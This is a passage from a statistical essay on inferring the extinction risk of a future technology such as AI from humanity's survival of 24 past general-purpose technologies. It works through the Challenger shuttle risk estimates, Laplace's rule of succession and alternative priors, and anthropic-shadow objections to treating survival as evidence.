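Before that launch, the exact form of the rule would have given an upper bound of 11.7 percent per flight, or about 1 in 8.5, the same as for the technologies. NASA's managers believed that the risk was far lower. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he wrote that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. He pointed out that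 the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The very low figures did not come from flight records. According to Jones in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, an early study found a failure rate of about 1 in 40 for solid-fuel boosters. NASA set that history aside and assumed 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000, as a matter of "engineering judgment". A later internal analysis gave 1 in 100,000 for the kind of booster failure that destroyed *Challenger*.

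In 1983, the analyst R. K. Weatherwax made more use of failure data and arrived at a less optimistic estimate of about 1 in 35 per flight, according to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett.

Near the end of the shuttle programme, NASA estimated how risky its earlier flights had been. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin 2011) applied the agency's most recent risk model, which included what engineers had learned from 30 years of flights and two accidents, to the shuttle as it had been at earlier dates. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr 2015) gives Hamlin's result for the first flight as 1 in 12. *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard 2011) quotes a newspaper story, published before the study, that gave slightly higher risks of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and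 1 in 10 for the next 16, including *Challenger*'s last.

The table compares these estimates with the record. For simplicity, each row except the last assumes the same risk on every flight.

| Estimate | Risk per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights | Chance of at least one loss in 25 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | 0.025% |
| Working engineers | 1 in 100 | 79% | 22% |
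| Weatherwax, 1983 | 1 in 35 | 50% | 52% |
| Hamlin, for the first flight | 1 in 12 | 12% | 89% |
| Newspaper's figures for Hamlin's study | 1 in 9, then 1 in 10 | 7% | 94% |

All five estimates are below the upper bound, so the 24 safe flights alone could not have justified rejecting any of them, even though the highest is more than 10,000 times the lowest. NASA would have needed 299 safe flights to bring the bound down to the engineers' figure and about 300,000 to bring it down to the managers' figure. Feynman wrote in his appendix that if the risk were really as low as 1 in 100,000, testing would produce only a string of perfect flights, which would show little except that the risk was probably below a limit set by the number of flights.

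If Hamlin's analysis is right, the first 24 crews had only about a 1 in 10 chance of all returning safely. The engineers were much closer to the truth than their managers, but they still underestimated the risk by a factor of about eight or ten.

Feynman thought other evidence should have counted for more. Of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought the failure rate might be 1 in 50 for a mature design, and below 1 in 100 with special care. There had also been warnings on the shuttle's own flights. Hot gas had eroded the O-rings on several of them, which the designers had never intended. Officials noted that the erosion had gone only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in a test, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that a bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam has no safety factor, since the design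 did not allow for any cracks.

This kind of evidence doesn't affect the rule of three, which depends only on whether each shuttle came back. A flight with a badly eroded seal counts as one trial without a failure, just as a flight with no damage does. Any narrow escapes in the record of technologies would also count as trials without a failure.

NASA's officials treated each safe return as a reason to accept the same fault on the next flight. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is "little comfort for the next". Benjamin and colleagues conclude that before both shuttle accidents, people knew the parts involved could fail but underestimated the danger, largely because earlier successes had made them overconfident. They calculate that the true risk just before *Challenger*'s last flight was about five times what a detailed analysis at the time would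 have found.

Over the whole programme, NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, *Challenger* and *Columbia*, or about 1 in 68. This average is close to the engineers' estimate, but it combines periods with very different risks. Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights and dropped substantially only after accidents had revealed its main causes. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the redesign after *Challenger* cut the risk by about 40 percent. It later rose by about 80 percent when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the external fuel tank and more debris began to hit the shuttle. By one of the last flights, it had fallen to about 1 in 90.

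A safe record from before the foam changed would have been a poor guide to later flights, even though the shuttle was mostly the same machine. The 24 technologies differ from each other, and from AI, far more than one shuttle flight differed from the next.

The shuttle cannot test the rule, because its failure is what makes it a tempting example. Many machines have worked 24 times and then worked on the twenty-fifth, and nobody writes about them. The rule also did not fail in this case, since all of the later estimates of the early risk are below the bound. Even if the true risk had been above it, one case could not show how often the method goes wrong, because a bound at 95 percent confidence is expected to be too low occasionally.

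## Computing the chance for the next technology with the rule of succession

The upper bound shows which risks fit badly with the record, but it does not give the chance of extinction from the next technology. The rule of succession gives one by combining the record with a prior. Without a prior, dividing the number of extinctions by the number of technologies gives zero, which is far too confident. The same method would have put the chance of losing the space shuttle *Challenger* on its last flight at zero.

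### Laplace's sunrise problem

The method behind the rule goes back to a 1774 paper by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has happened n times in a row, the rule gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will happen again. Laplace's most famous example is in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (Laplace 1902, translated from a work first published in 1814), where he calculated how likely the sun was to rise the next day, given that it had risen every day for 5,000 years. The odds were 1,826,214 to 1. For technologies, the repeated event is humanity's survival. If humanity has survived 24 technologies in a row, the rule gives a 25/26 chance of surviving the next one and a 1/26, or 3.8 percent, chance of extinction.

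The derivation has four steps. As before, p is the chance that any one technology causes extinction.

1. Start with the uniform prior. Its graph is a flat line at height 1, from p = 0 to p = 1.
2. Multiply the height of the line at each value of p by the chance of a clean record at that value, (1 − p)^24. The graph keeps almost its full height near zero and falls to almost nothing by 20 percent.
3. The area under this new curve is 1/25. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so multiply the curve by 25. The result, 25(1 − p)^24, is the posterior, which statisticians call a Beta(1,25) distribution.
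4. The chance that the next technology causes extinction is the average value of p under the posterior. This comes to 25 × (1/25 − 1/26), or 1/26.

The same answer follows without calculus. Suppose someone draws 26 random numbers between 0 and 1. The first is p, and the other 25 belong to technologies, each of which causes extinction if its number is lower than p. If none of the first 24 technologies causes extinction, p is the lowest of the first 25 numbers. The next technology then causes extinction only if its number is lower than p, which would make it the lowest of all 26. The last number drawn has a 1 in 26 chance of being the lowest, whatever the order of the others.

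The rule gives the same chance for the next technology no matter how many technologies people will ever invent. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, recounts that in 1799 the Swiss mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier derived the same formula for a finite number of trials, and that several others rediscovered it, including the philosopher C. D. Broad in 1918.

A more serious problem is that the rule requires any order of the same outcomes to be equally likely. In the 1920s, the philosopher W. E. Johnson showed that this condition is enough, and that events need not resemble draws from an urn, as Laplace's followers had supposed. For technologies, the condition means that an extinction caused by the wheel must have been just as plausible beforehand as one caused by biotechnology. Anyone who thinks that modern inventions are more dangerous than ancient ones will reject this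 condition, and the simple form of the rule is then the wrong one to use.

### The posterior behind the 4 percent

The figure of 3.8 percent is an average over many possible risks. The median of the posterior is 2.7 percent, so the true risk is as likely to be below 2.7 percent as above it. The average is higher because the posterior has a long tail, with a 7 percent chance that the risk per technology is above 10 percent.

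The posterior's 95 percent limit is 11.3 percent, close to the 11.7 percent bound from the exact form of the rule of three. The two are close because their formulas are nearly the same. Under the posterior, the chance that the risk is above x is (1 − x)^25, which is also the chance of 25 clean trials if the risk is x. The uniform prior therefore has the same effect on the limit as one extra clean technology.

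Only the 11.3 percent limit describes how probable different levels of risk are, and with a different prior it would no longer be close to the 11.7 percent bound. Someone who initially thought the first technology had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction could have a 95 percent limit of 0.3 percent, while the bound would still be 11.7 percent.

Richard Price, who published Thomas Bayes's essay on probability after Bayes's death, considered the sunrise before Laplace did. As Zabell explains, Price calculated the chance that another sunrise was more likely than not for a person newly arrived in the world, whereas Laplace calculated the chance of the next sunrise itself. Applied to technologies, Price's question is whether the extinction risk per technology is above 50 percent. With a uniform prior and 24 technologies that did not cause extinction, the chance that it is above 50 percent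 is (1/2)^25, or about 1 in 34 million. Almost any reasonable prior would also make so high a risk very unlikely given this record, but the record does not settle how likely the next technology is to cause extinction.

### Applying the prior to the past

One way to test a prior is to work out what it implies before any trials take place. Under the uniform prior, the first technology has a 1 in 2 chance of causing extinction. If people survive it, the chance is 1 in 3 for the second and 1 in 4 for the third. Someone who held this prior before farming began would have thought domesticating plants and then animals had a combined two-thirds chance of killing everyone.

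Under the uniform prior, the chance of surviving all 24 technologies is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on up to 24/25. Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves 1/25, or 4 percent. The convention behind the upper bound is to reject any risk that gives the clean record less than a 5 percent chance, and the uniform prior fails that test.

Zabell traces the problem to "hidden baggage" in the assumption that all values of p are equally likely. In the drug example, the uniform prior makes every possible number of injured patients, from 0 to 24, equally likely. A drug that harms nobody is then no more likely than one that harms exactly 17 patients, or all 24. People don't think about drugs that way, even though the assumption may look neutral.

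Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, found the same fault when he used the rule to forecast the arrival of AI that could do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. He counted each year of research since 1956 as a trial. The uniform prior gave a 50 percent chance of success in the first year and 91 percent within the first ten years, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. He called the 50 percent figure "implausibly high" and pointed out that the error carries over into later forecasts, which remain too high even after failures have lowered them.

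Davidson also noticed that the result for the early years depends on how finely one divides time. Using one-month trials instead of one-year trials raises the chance of success in the first decade from 91 to 99 percent. Similarly, splitting each of the 24 technologies into two would cut humanity's chance of surviving them all from 1 in 25 to 1 in 49, even though the history would be the same.

### Applying the prior to the future

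With a uniform prior, Harling's formula for future draws from the urn, m/(n + m + 1), gives a 24 in 49 chance, or 49 percent, that at least one of the next 24 technologies causes extinction. This is lower than the 61 percent that comes from applying a constant risk of 3.8 percent 24 times, because each technology people survive would lower the estimated risk from later ones. Over the next 1,000 technologies, the chance of extinction rises to 98 percent.

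Versions of this result have bothered people for almost two centuries. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes mentioned a German professor named Bobek, who used Laplace's assumptions to show that the sun had no more than about a two-thirds chance of rising every day for the next 4,000 years. Zabell redid the calculation and got 56 percent. The statistician Harold Jeffreys, quoted in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023), objected that such low confidence "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's".

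The English mathematician Augustus De Morgan accepted the result, arguing in 1838 that no finite experience could justify the belief that the future would match the past forever. Zabell calls this defence "stonewalling", and it seems stubborn for the sunrise, since astronomers know why the sun rises. It is more reasonable for technologies, because nobody knows of a law that makes inventions safe. The twentieth century produced seven general-purpose technologies, and at that rate another 24 would take about 340 years. A 49 percent chance of extinction over that time is alarming, but not absurd in the way Bobek's result is. The calculation about the past is the stronger objection, because it concerns technologies that people understand well.

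### Whether these results discredit the prior

Keynes thought they did, and he had further objections. After a single trial in which an event does not happen, the rule gives it a 1 in 3 chance of happening in the next. But it is easy to think of more than three mutually exclusive events that did not happen in that trial, and they cannot each have a 1 in 3 chance.

The same contradiction arises after 24 trials. No technology has left exactly one person alive, or exactly two, or any other number up to 26. Together with extinction, these make 27 mutually exclusive outcomes that have never occurred. If each has a 1 in 26 chance, their chances add up to more than 100 percent.

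Johnson's version of the rule removes the contradiction by accounting for the number of kinds of outcome. With t kinds, the chance of a particular kind that has never occurred is 1/(24 + t). Laplace's rule is the case with two kinds, extinction and survival. Adding a third, such as a collapse from which people recover, lowers the chance of extinction only slightly, from 1 in 26 to 1 in 27. With 100 kinds, it falls to 1 in 124, or 0.8 percent. The history is the same in each case, so anyone who wants the prior to represent complete ignorance needs a reason to prefer one way of dividing up the outcomes.

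Keynes also pointed out that ignorance about the parts of an event differs from ignorance about the whole. Suppose a technology causes extinction only if it creates a deadly enough danger and people fail to contain it. If every value is equally plausible for each of these two chances, small values of their product are more plausible than large ones. The first technology then has a 25 percent chance of causing extinction, compared with 50 percent under the rule of succession. After 24 technologies without an extinction, the chance for the next is 2.9 percent instead of 3.8.

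Keynes also disputed the idea that experience supports a uniform prior. The statistician Karl Pearson had defended the assumption by claiming that real frequencies do not tend to cluster around any particular value. Keynes replied that they cluster heavily near zero and one, and that people usually know which end to expect. He wrote that it would be preposterous to think the share of a population with red hair, or with the name Jones, is as likely to be above half as below it. The same objection applies to extinction risk, because causing the death of all humans is surely a rarer property than having red hair.

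Laplace's defenders can answer that he never meant the rule to express everything he knew. Right after giving his odds on the sunrise, he wrote that they were "incomparably greater" for someone who understood what governs the days and seasons. De Morgan called such probabilities "merely minima", which other knowledge could increase. On this reading, 4 percent is the answer for someone who knows that there were 24 trials and no extinctions, but knows nothing else about the technologies.

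Probably no one could be in that position. Zabell observes that understanding a description of an event requires some knowledge of the event. Anyone who understands "the death of all humans" knows that it means a death in every household in every inhabited place. That knowledge alone is a good reason to think that the first technology had less than an even chance of causing it.

Other knowledge can raise or lower the chance of surviving the next technology, so De Morgan's idea of a minimum doesn't guarantee that the chance of survival is at least 25/26, or that the chance of extinction is at most 1/26. In the nineteenth century, the logician John Venn objected to the rule with cases in which past successes make another success less likely. For example, if people knew that Bostrom's urn of inventions held 50 balls and that exactly one was black, the chance of drawing the black ball first would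 be 1 in 50. After 24 harmless draws, 26 balls would remain, and the chance for the next draw would have risen to 1 in 26. Laplace's rule gives the same figure, but under the rule each harmless trial lowers the chance of extinction.

So the uniform prior does not describe what any informed person believed before the record began. Someone could still arrive at 4 percent from different starting assumptions, but they would have to defend those assumptions rather than just call them neutral.

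### Three other priors

Many priors can be treated as imaginary trials added to the real ones. Davidson explains the uniform prior this way, as one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. For technologies, these are one extinction and one survival. Adding them to the record gives 1 extinction in 26 trials.

The Jeffreys prior adds half an extinction and half a survival to the record, so the chance for the next technology is 0.5/25, or 2.0 percent. It gives more weight than the uniform prior to risks close to 0 or 1, which fits Keynes's point about clustering. But it is symmetric, so it still gives the first technology a 50 percent chance of causing extinction.

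**Half the weight on a risk of exactly zero.** The British scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a rule like this in 1932. It starts with a 50 percent chance that technologies of this sort can never cause extinction, and spreads the other 50 percent uniformly over all values of p. If the risk is zero, a clean record is certain. If it isn't, the record has a 1 in 25 chance. The record's odds factor, the number by which it multiplies the odds of zero risk, is therefore 25. The odds go from 1 to 1 to 25 to 1, which leaves a 1 in 26 chance that the risk is not zero. If it is not zero, the chance that the next technology causes extinction is also 1 in 26. Multiplying the two gives an overall chance of 1 in 676, or about 0.15 percent.

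To address the problem with the uniform prior, Davidson chooses a plausible chance for the first trial and then updates it on the record. He calls this a "semi-informative" prior. If the chance for the first trial is 1/N and the prior contains one imaginary success, the chance after n failures is 1/(N + n). Starting with one imaginary extinction in 1,000 imaginary trials, the chance after 24 technologies without an extinction is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1 percent. The 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration here. Davidson used numbers of that size for the yearly chance of a breakthrough in AI, which has no bearing on how often technologies kill everyone.

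| Prior | Chance that the first technology causes extinction | Chance of surviving all 24 | Chance for the next technology | Chance of extinction from the next 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 4% | 3.8% | 49% |
| Jeffreys | 50% | 11% | 2.0% | 29% |
| Half the weight on zero risk | 25% | 52% | 0.15% | 1.9% |
| First-trial chance of 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 98% | 0.1% | 2.3% |

The highest figure for the next technology is almost 40 times the lowest, although all four come from the same 24 trials. The uniform prior gives nearly twice the risk that the Jeffreys prior does, though statisticians call both "noninformative". Kerman points out that the effect of such priors is most noticeable when an event has never occurred, or has occurred every time. Winkler and colleagues warn that different noninformative priors can give conflicting results for records with no events.

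Haldane's approach is very sensitive to how much weight one puts on zero risk. If that weight is 10 percent instead of 50, a formula from Wagenmakers and colleagues gives a chance of 1.0 percent for the next technology. If it is 90 percent, the chance is 0.02 percent.

Zabell argues that giving a universal law no weight at all amounts to certainty that the law is false, so it is not a neutral choice. Someone with the uniform prior is certain that extinction will come eventually if people keep inventing things. That is a strong claim to make from ignorance, but so is a 50 percent chance that no general-purpose technology could ever kill everyone. Wagenmakers and colleagues use the example of Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A single fact of arithmetic could make that true in every case, but it is hard to think of a fact that would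 make writing, railways and biotechnology all perfectly safe.

Someone who cannot decide between priors can combine them, as Davidson does, by giving each a weight and then adjusting the weights according to how probable each prior made the record. Suppose the uniform prior and the 1 in 1,000 prior start with equal weight. The clean record had a 4 percent chance under the uniform prior and a 98 percent chance under the other, so the weight on the uniform prior drops from 50 percent to about 4 percent. The combined chance for the next technology is 0.25 percent, and more than half of that still comes from the uniform prior. This adjustment assumes that people can treat their own survival as ordinary evidence, which some dispute.

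### What the record and the prior each contribute

Davidson's formula separates the prior's contribution from the record's. The chance of extinction starts at 1/N and falls to 1/(N + 24) after 24 trials without one. The uniform prior sets N to 2, which gives 1/26, so 2 of the 26 in the denominator come from the prior and 24 come from the record.

That makes the prior look unimportant, but the result is 4 percent only because N is so small.

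| Chance for the first technology | Chance after 24 clean trials | Reduction due to the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 26 (3.8%) | 92% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 34 (2.9%) | 71% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 124 (0.8%) | 19% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,024 (0.1%) | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,024 (0.01%) | 0.2% |

Someone who began by thinking that technologies were very dangerous has to lower their estimate a lot after seeing the record, to about 3 or 4 percent in the first two rows. The record barely changes an estimate that began at 1 in 1,000. Halving that estimate would take about 1,000 technologies without an extinction.

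In the posterior, about three-fifths of the 4 percent comes from the possibility that the risk per technology is above 5 percent, and only about 3 percent of it comes from risks below 1 percent. This is because the uniform prior puts just 1 percent of its weight on risks below 1 percent. The clean record raises that share to 22 percent but cannot raise it much further, because 24 trials barely distinguish one small risk from another. Someone who starts out thinking that most inventions carry a risk below 1 percent will get a figure well below 4 percent, and most of the difference will come from that starting belief.

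## Checking whether survivors can learn from their own survival

Both rules use humanity's survival of 24 technologies as evidence, and many people object to that. An extinction would have left nobody to count technologies, so survivors will find no extinctions in their record however dangerous the technologies were. Philosophers call this effect observation selection.

An example with two hypotheses shows how much the objection matters. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that general-purpose technologies are completely safe or that each has a 20 percent chance of causing extinction. Surviving all 24 is certain under the safe hypothesis and has a probability of 0.8^24, or about 0.5 percent, under the dangerous one. The record therefore multiplies the odds of the safe hypothesis by 212, and the probability of the dangerous one falls from 50 percent to about 0.5 percent. The chance that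 the next technology causes extinction falls from 10 percent to about 0.1 percent.

If the objection is right, the clean record should not move any of these estimates from their starting values. Survivors would see a clean record under either hypothesis, so the odds factor is 1 and the dangerous hypothesis stays at 50 percent. The upper bound also disappears, because it relies on a clean record being improbable if the risk is high. Even a 90 percent risk per technology would fit what survivors see. The rule of succession would still give a 1 in 2 chance for the next technology, just as it did for the first.

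### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gave the objection its best-known form. The "shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could observe because they include a catastrophe too severe or too recent for observers to exist today. For example, if a 100-kilometre asteroid had hit Earth within the last million years, nobody would be here to find the crater, so the absence of such a crater does not show that these impacts are rare.

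The simplest model uses two numbers. P is the chance that a catastrophe, such as a huge volcanic eruption, happens in a given period, and Q is the chance that humanity survives it. Humanity can reach the end of the period with no eruption, which has a chance of 1 − P, or by living through one, which has a chance of PQ. The chance that survivors find an eruption in their past is therefore PQ/(1 − P + PQ). If P is 50 percent and Q is 10 percent, this comes to 1 in 11, so the true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times what survivors would infer from their history.

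The factor of 5.5 grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly wipe out humanity. Extinction caused by a technology is by definition such an event, so the record of 24 technologies is an extreme case of the problem.

Ćirković and colleagues apply the argument to the safety of particle colliders. In 1983, the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees considered whether a collider could trigger a collapse of the vacuum, a hypothetical process that would destroy the Earth and much else. They thought it could not, because cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth and Moon at much higher energies for about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this record is not reassuring, since nobody could have observed a planet that the process had destroyed.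 They are less worried about dangers that people can study without relying on the Earth's survival. For instance, astronomers can estimate the chance of a collision with a black hole from what they know about nearby stars.

### The firing squad

A common reply is the philosopher John Leslie's story of a prisoner who faces a firing squad, hears the shots and finds that every marksman has missed. Most people would suspect that the marksmen had missed on purpose, even though the prisoner could decide that no explanation is needed because a dead prisoner would not be there to wonder about it.

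To make the story match the two-hypothesis example, suppose there are 24 marksmen, and the prisoner thinks it equally likely that their rifles all hold blanks or all hold live rounds. The marksmen are poor shots, so each live round has a 20 percent chance of killing. A prisoner who survives should be more than 99 percent sure that the rounds were blanks, and so should a spectator who was never in danger. If the prisoner could learn nothing from surviving, the two would have to disagree about the rifles after watching the same event.

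The philosopher Elliott Sober accepted that observation selection affects cases like this. In *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005), Jonathan Weisberg argues that Sober was confused about which information a person should treat as background. A prisoner who takes survival as given before weighing the evidence will learn nothing from it, but survival is what the prisoner has just discovered.

The analogy is imperfect because the prisoner was alive before the shots and could have expected to die, whereas nobody alive today was alive before the wheel was invented. To test whether this difference matters, imagine that the prisoner has a daughter a year later. She exists only because her parent survived, and she was not alive before the shots. When she hears the story, she still has as much reason as the spectator to think that the rounds were blanks.

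How the survivor was found matters more. Suppose a journalist searches the records of thousands of executions until she finds a prisoner who lived, and interviews him. She would probably have found a survivor even if every squad had used live rounds, so she can learn little about firing squads from his survival. The analogy between humanity and a prisoner who survives a firing squad therefore works only if humanity was not picked out because it survived, as the journalist's prisoner was.

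### Why Thomas thinks survival is evidence

The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the shadow makes no difference to estimates of risk. He holds that people's beliefs should depend on the evidence they have, and that whether they could have had different evidence does not matter in itself.

Bostrom's *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* illustrates observation selection with a catch of a hundred fish, all more than six inches long. The catch is no evidence about smaller fish if they can slip through the net. Thomas points out that this depends on where the net came from. If someone had designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes would be evidence that the pond had no small fish. He thinks humanity's existence at this late date is similar, because it guarantees that the record contains no extinction but is also more likely if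 the risk has been low.

He then imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where nobody is in danger. Jill would exist whatever happened on Earth, so Earth's history is ordinary evidence for her. If she learned that people there had survived 24 technologies, she would give the dangerous hypothesis a probability of about 0.5 percent. Jack can know everything Jill knows about Earth. The only difference between them is their identity, which has no bearing on how dangerous the technologies were, so Jack should reach the same conclusion.

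Thomas accepts the arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5 but says it solves a different problem. The calculation starts from a known risk and derives what survivors will usually see, whereas people with a historical record have to infer the risk from what they see.

Suppose the record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption, humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving any eruption, and the risk of an eruption is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11 per period. Among worlds that survive, this record is about four times as common if the risk is 1 in 2, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. But a world is about 280 times as likely to survive all 11 periods if the risk is 1 in 11. Together, these two facts favour the lower risk by about 72 to 1, the same result as simply counting eruptions.

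### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

One remaining complication is that the number of people who ever live depends on how dangerous technologies are. Philosophers disagree about how people should account for this, and most of the debate is about two rules.

Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* sets out the self-sampling assumption, under which people should reason as if they had been picked at random from all the observers in their reference class. A reference class here is a set of observers, such as all humans who ever live, not a set of past cases. Under the self-indication assumption, a person's existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more people exist, in proportion to the number of people.

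An online essay, *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, applies both rules to the Cold War. It compares a world in which the Cold War had a 99 percent chance of causing extinction with one in which the chance was 10 percent, and assumes they are equally likely at the start. For someone living after the Cold War, both rules give odds of 90 to 1 for the safer world, as ordinary updating does. The rules agree because the histories that remain possible have equal populations.

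The same happens with the 24 technologies in a simple case where there is only one civilization, the same number of people live between each technology and the next, and nobody lives after the present interval. Before people know when they live, self-sampling gives the dangerous hypothesis a 50 percent chance. Self-indication gives it 17 percent, because a dangerous world usually contains fewer people. Once they learn that they live after the twenty-fourth technology, both rules give it 0.5 percent.

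The rules can disagree if there are future people or other civilizations. The table gives the chance that the dangerous hypothesis is true in four cases. The last two cases assume that there are very many civilizations, that technology is equally dangerous in all of them, and that none has gone beyond 24 technologies.

| Who exists, and who is in the reference class | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
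|---|---|---|
| One civilization with nobody after the present interval; everyone | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| One civilization that may go on to 1,000 more technologies; everyone | 15% | 0.5% |
| Many civilizations; everyone | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Many civilizations; only people living after 24 technologies | 50% | 0.5% |

The 15 percent in the second row comes from the doomsday argument. Our early position would be surprising if technology is safe, because almost everyone would live later than we do. It would be less surprising if technology is dangerous, because few people would come after us. This is a reason to take the dangerous hypothesis more seriously, but it has nothing to do with our inability to observe past extinctions.

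In the third row, self-sampling treats a late position as evidence of safety, because most people in dangerous civilizations live before the twenty-fourth technology. Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark used a similar idea in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) to estimate how often cosmic disasters destroy planets. If these disasters were frequent, observers would mostly live on planets that formed early, but Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. According to Thomas, their method shows with 95 percent confidence that the disasters are at least 2.5 billion years apart on average. He calculates that treating survival as ordinary evidence would give 4.5 billion years, which is not very different.

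The original objection is completely right only in the last row. With enough civilizations, some people will live after 24 technologies even if technology is dangerous, and all of them will see a clean record. They learn nothing from seeing one, just as the journalist learns nothing from finding that her interviewee is alive. With a single civilization, even this narrow reference class would give 0.5 percent, because a dangerous world would usually have nobody left after 24 technologies.

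There is little reason to choose such a narrow reference class. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) argue in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* that the choice of reference class does not affect the important conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question. A class that excludes everyone who lived before the twenty-fourth technology seems too small for a question about how many technologies people survive.

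Both rules have problems. Self-indication strongly favours any theory on which the universe is crowded, which critics illustrate with a "presumptuous philosopher" who feels sure of such a theory before astronomers have tested it. Self-sampling leads to the doomsday argument and to disputes about the reference class. Brewer and colleagues propose a third approach, which they compare to running a simulation of the universe once. If any beings arise, the program picks one at random and reports its details. Otherwise it reports that there were none. Because the program could have reported no beings, a report that describes one is informative. It would not be if the program kept restarting until it produced survivors.

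Thomas prefers not to make ordinary risk estimates depend on any of this. He argues that people should match their beliefs to the chances they know, as they do with coins, and worry less about what someone would believe without knowing who they were. He developed this principle earlier, in *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (2021), and used it there against the doomsday argument. The dispute is still open, but the case for treating survival as evidence is much stronger. It agrees with how people reason about firing squads, and the clean record is no evidence at all only if one assumes both a very narrow reference class and a well-populated universe.

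### A test on 200,000 years of survival

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) faced the same objection in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, where they estimated the risk from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes. Fossils show that modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt), which is almost the same as the formula for a run of clean trials.

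"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" compares each possible extinction risk with a very low one of 1 in 100 million per year. At a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, humanity's survival is only a tenth as probable as at the very low risk, so the paper concludes that the true risk is likely below 1 in 87,000. At 1 in 14,000, survival is only a millionth as probable, and the paper treats higher risks as virtually impossible. Starting the record about 2 million years ago, when the genus *Homo* emerged, lowers the 1 in 87,000 bound to 1 in 870,000.

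To test for observation selection, they supposed that early humans could not study their own past until reaching a further stage, such as language, writing or science. They then used four models to examine what people who could exist only after that stage could learn from a long record.

1. The stage arrives by chance, and is equally likely to arrive in any year.
2. It arrives by chance but becomes more likely over time, perhaps because the population grows.
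3. It requires several chance steps in sequence.
4. It always takes a fixed number of years.

In the first model, observation selection hardly matters. Even if reaching the stage would normally take billions of years, the bound rises only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. A high risk of extinction leaves little time, so the few species that reach the stage must do so unusually early. Suppose reaching it normally takes a million years, but species typically die out after 1,000. The few that reach it will have taken about 1,000 years on average. A history of 200,000 years is therefore still good evidence that the risk is low.

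In the fixed-time model, by contrast, people could not have studied their past until 200,000 years had gone by, so everyone who does so will find a record at least that long, whatever the risk. The second and third models come close to this result if the chance rises steeply enough or if there are enough steps.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such rigid timing implausible. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 would give humanity about a 1 in 500 million chance of lasting 200,000 years. Anyone who thinks humanity was that lucky should also allow that science could have started early by luck. The third model could reconcile a high risk with humanity's long survival if it had 16 steps, but it would then give science less than a one in a trillion chance of arriving within the first 10,000 years. Archaeological evidence also suggests the timing was flexible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts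 of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

They also looked at evidence that depends less on human survival. Even their highest estimate for mammals, 1.8 extinctions per million years for each species, is consistent with the bounds of 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 14,000. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Most great ape species do not seem to have suffered a population collapse after the Toba supervolcano erupted about 74,000 years ago, which makes it less likely that humans survived by extraordinary luck.

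Thomas thinks the bounds were sound without any of these tests. The four models assume that humans reached the point where they could study their past, and use only the length of the record as further evidence. But humans had to survive long enough to reach that point, and the fact that they did is itself evidence of a low risk. When he includes that evidence, the correction disappears, leaving the original bounds.

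### Whether the test carries over to technologies

The models of natural extinction are less reassuring about the 24 technologies. They work because humans could have begun to study their past much earlier than they did. The equivalent starting point for general-purpose technologies is the number, m, that people need before they can estimate the risk from them. Someone who accepts the objection can count only the other 24 − m as trials.

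| What people need in order to ask | Technologies left as trials | Upper bound at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing on the list | 24 | 11.7% |
| The 11 technologies from before the factory system, counting money | 13 | 21% |
| Everything up to and including the computer | 3 | 63% |
| All 24 | 0 | None |

The second row describes someone in 1774, the year of Laplace's paper, who could have applied his method to farming, writing, printing and the rest. The third row fits people asking about AI in particular, since they must already have computers. Unlike science, that question cannot come up early by luck, so the fixed-time model is quite close to the truth here, although Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject it for human evolution.

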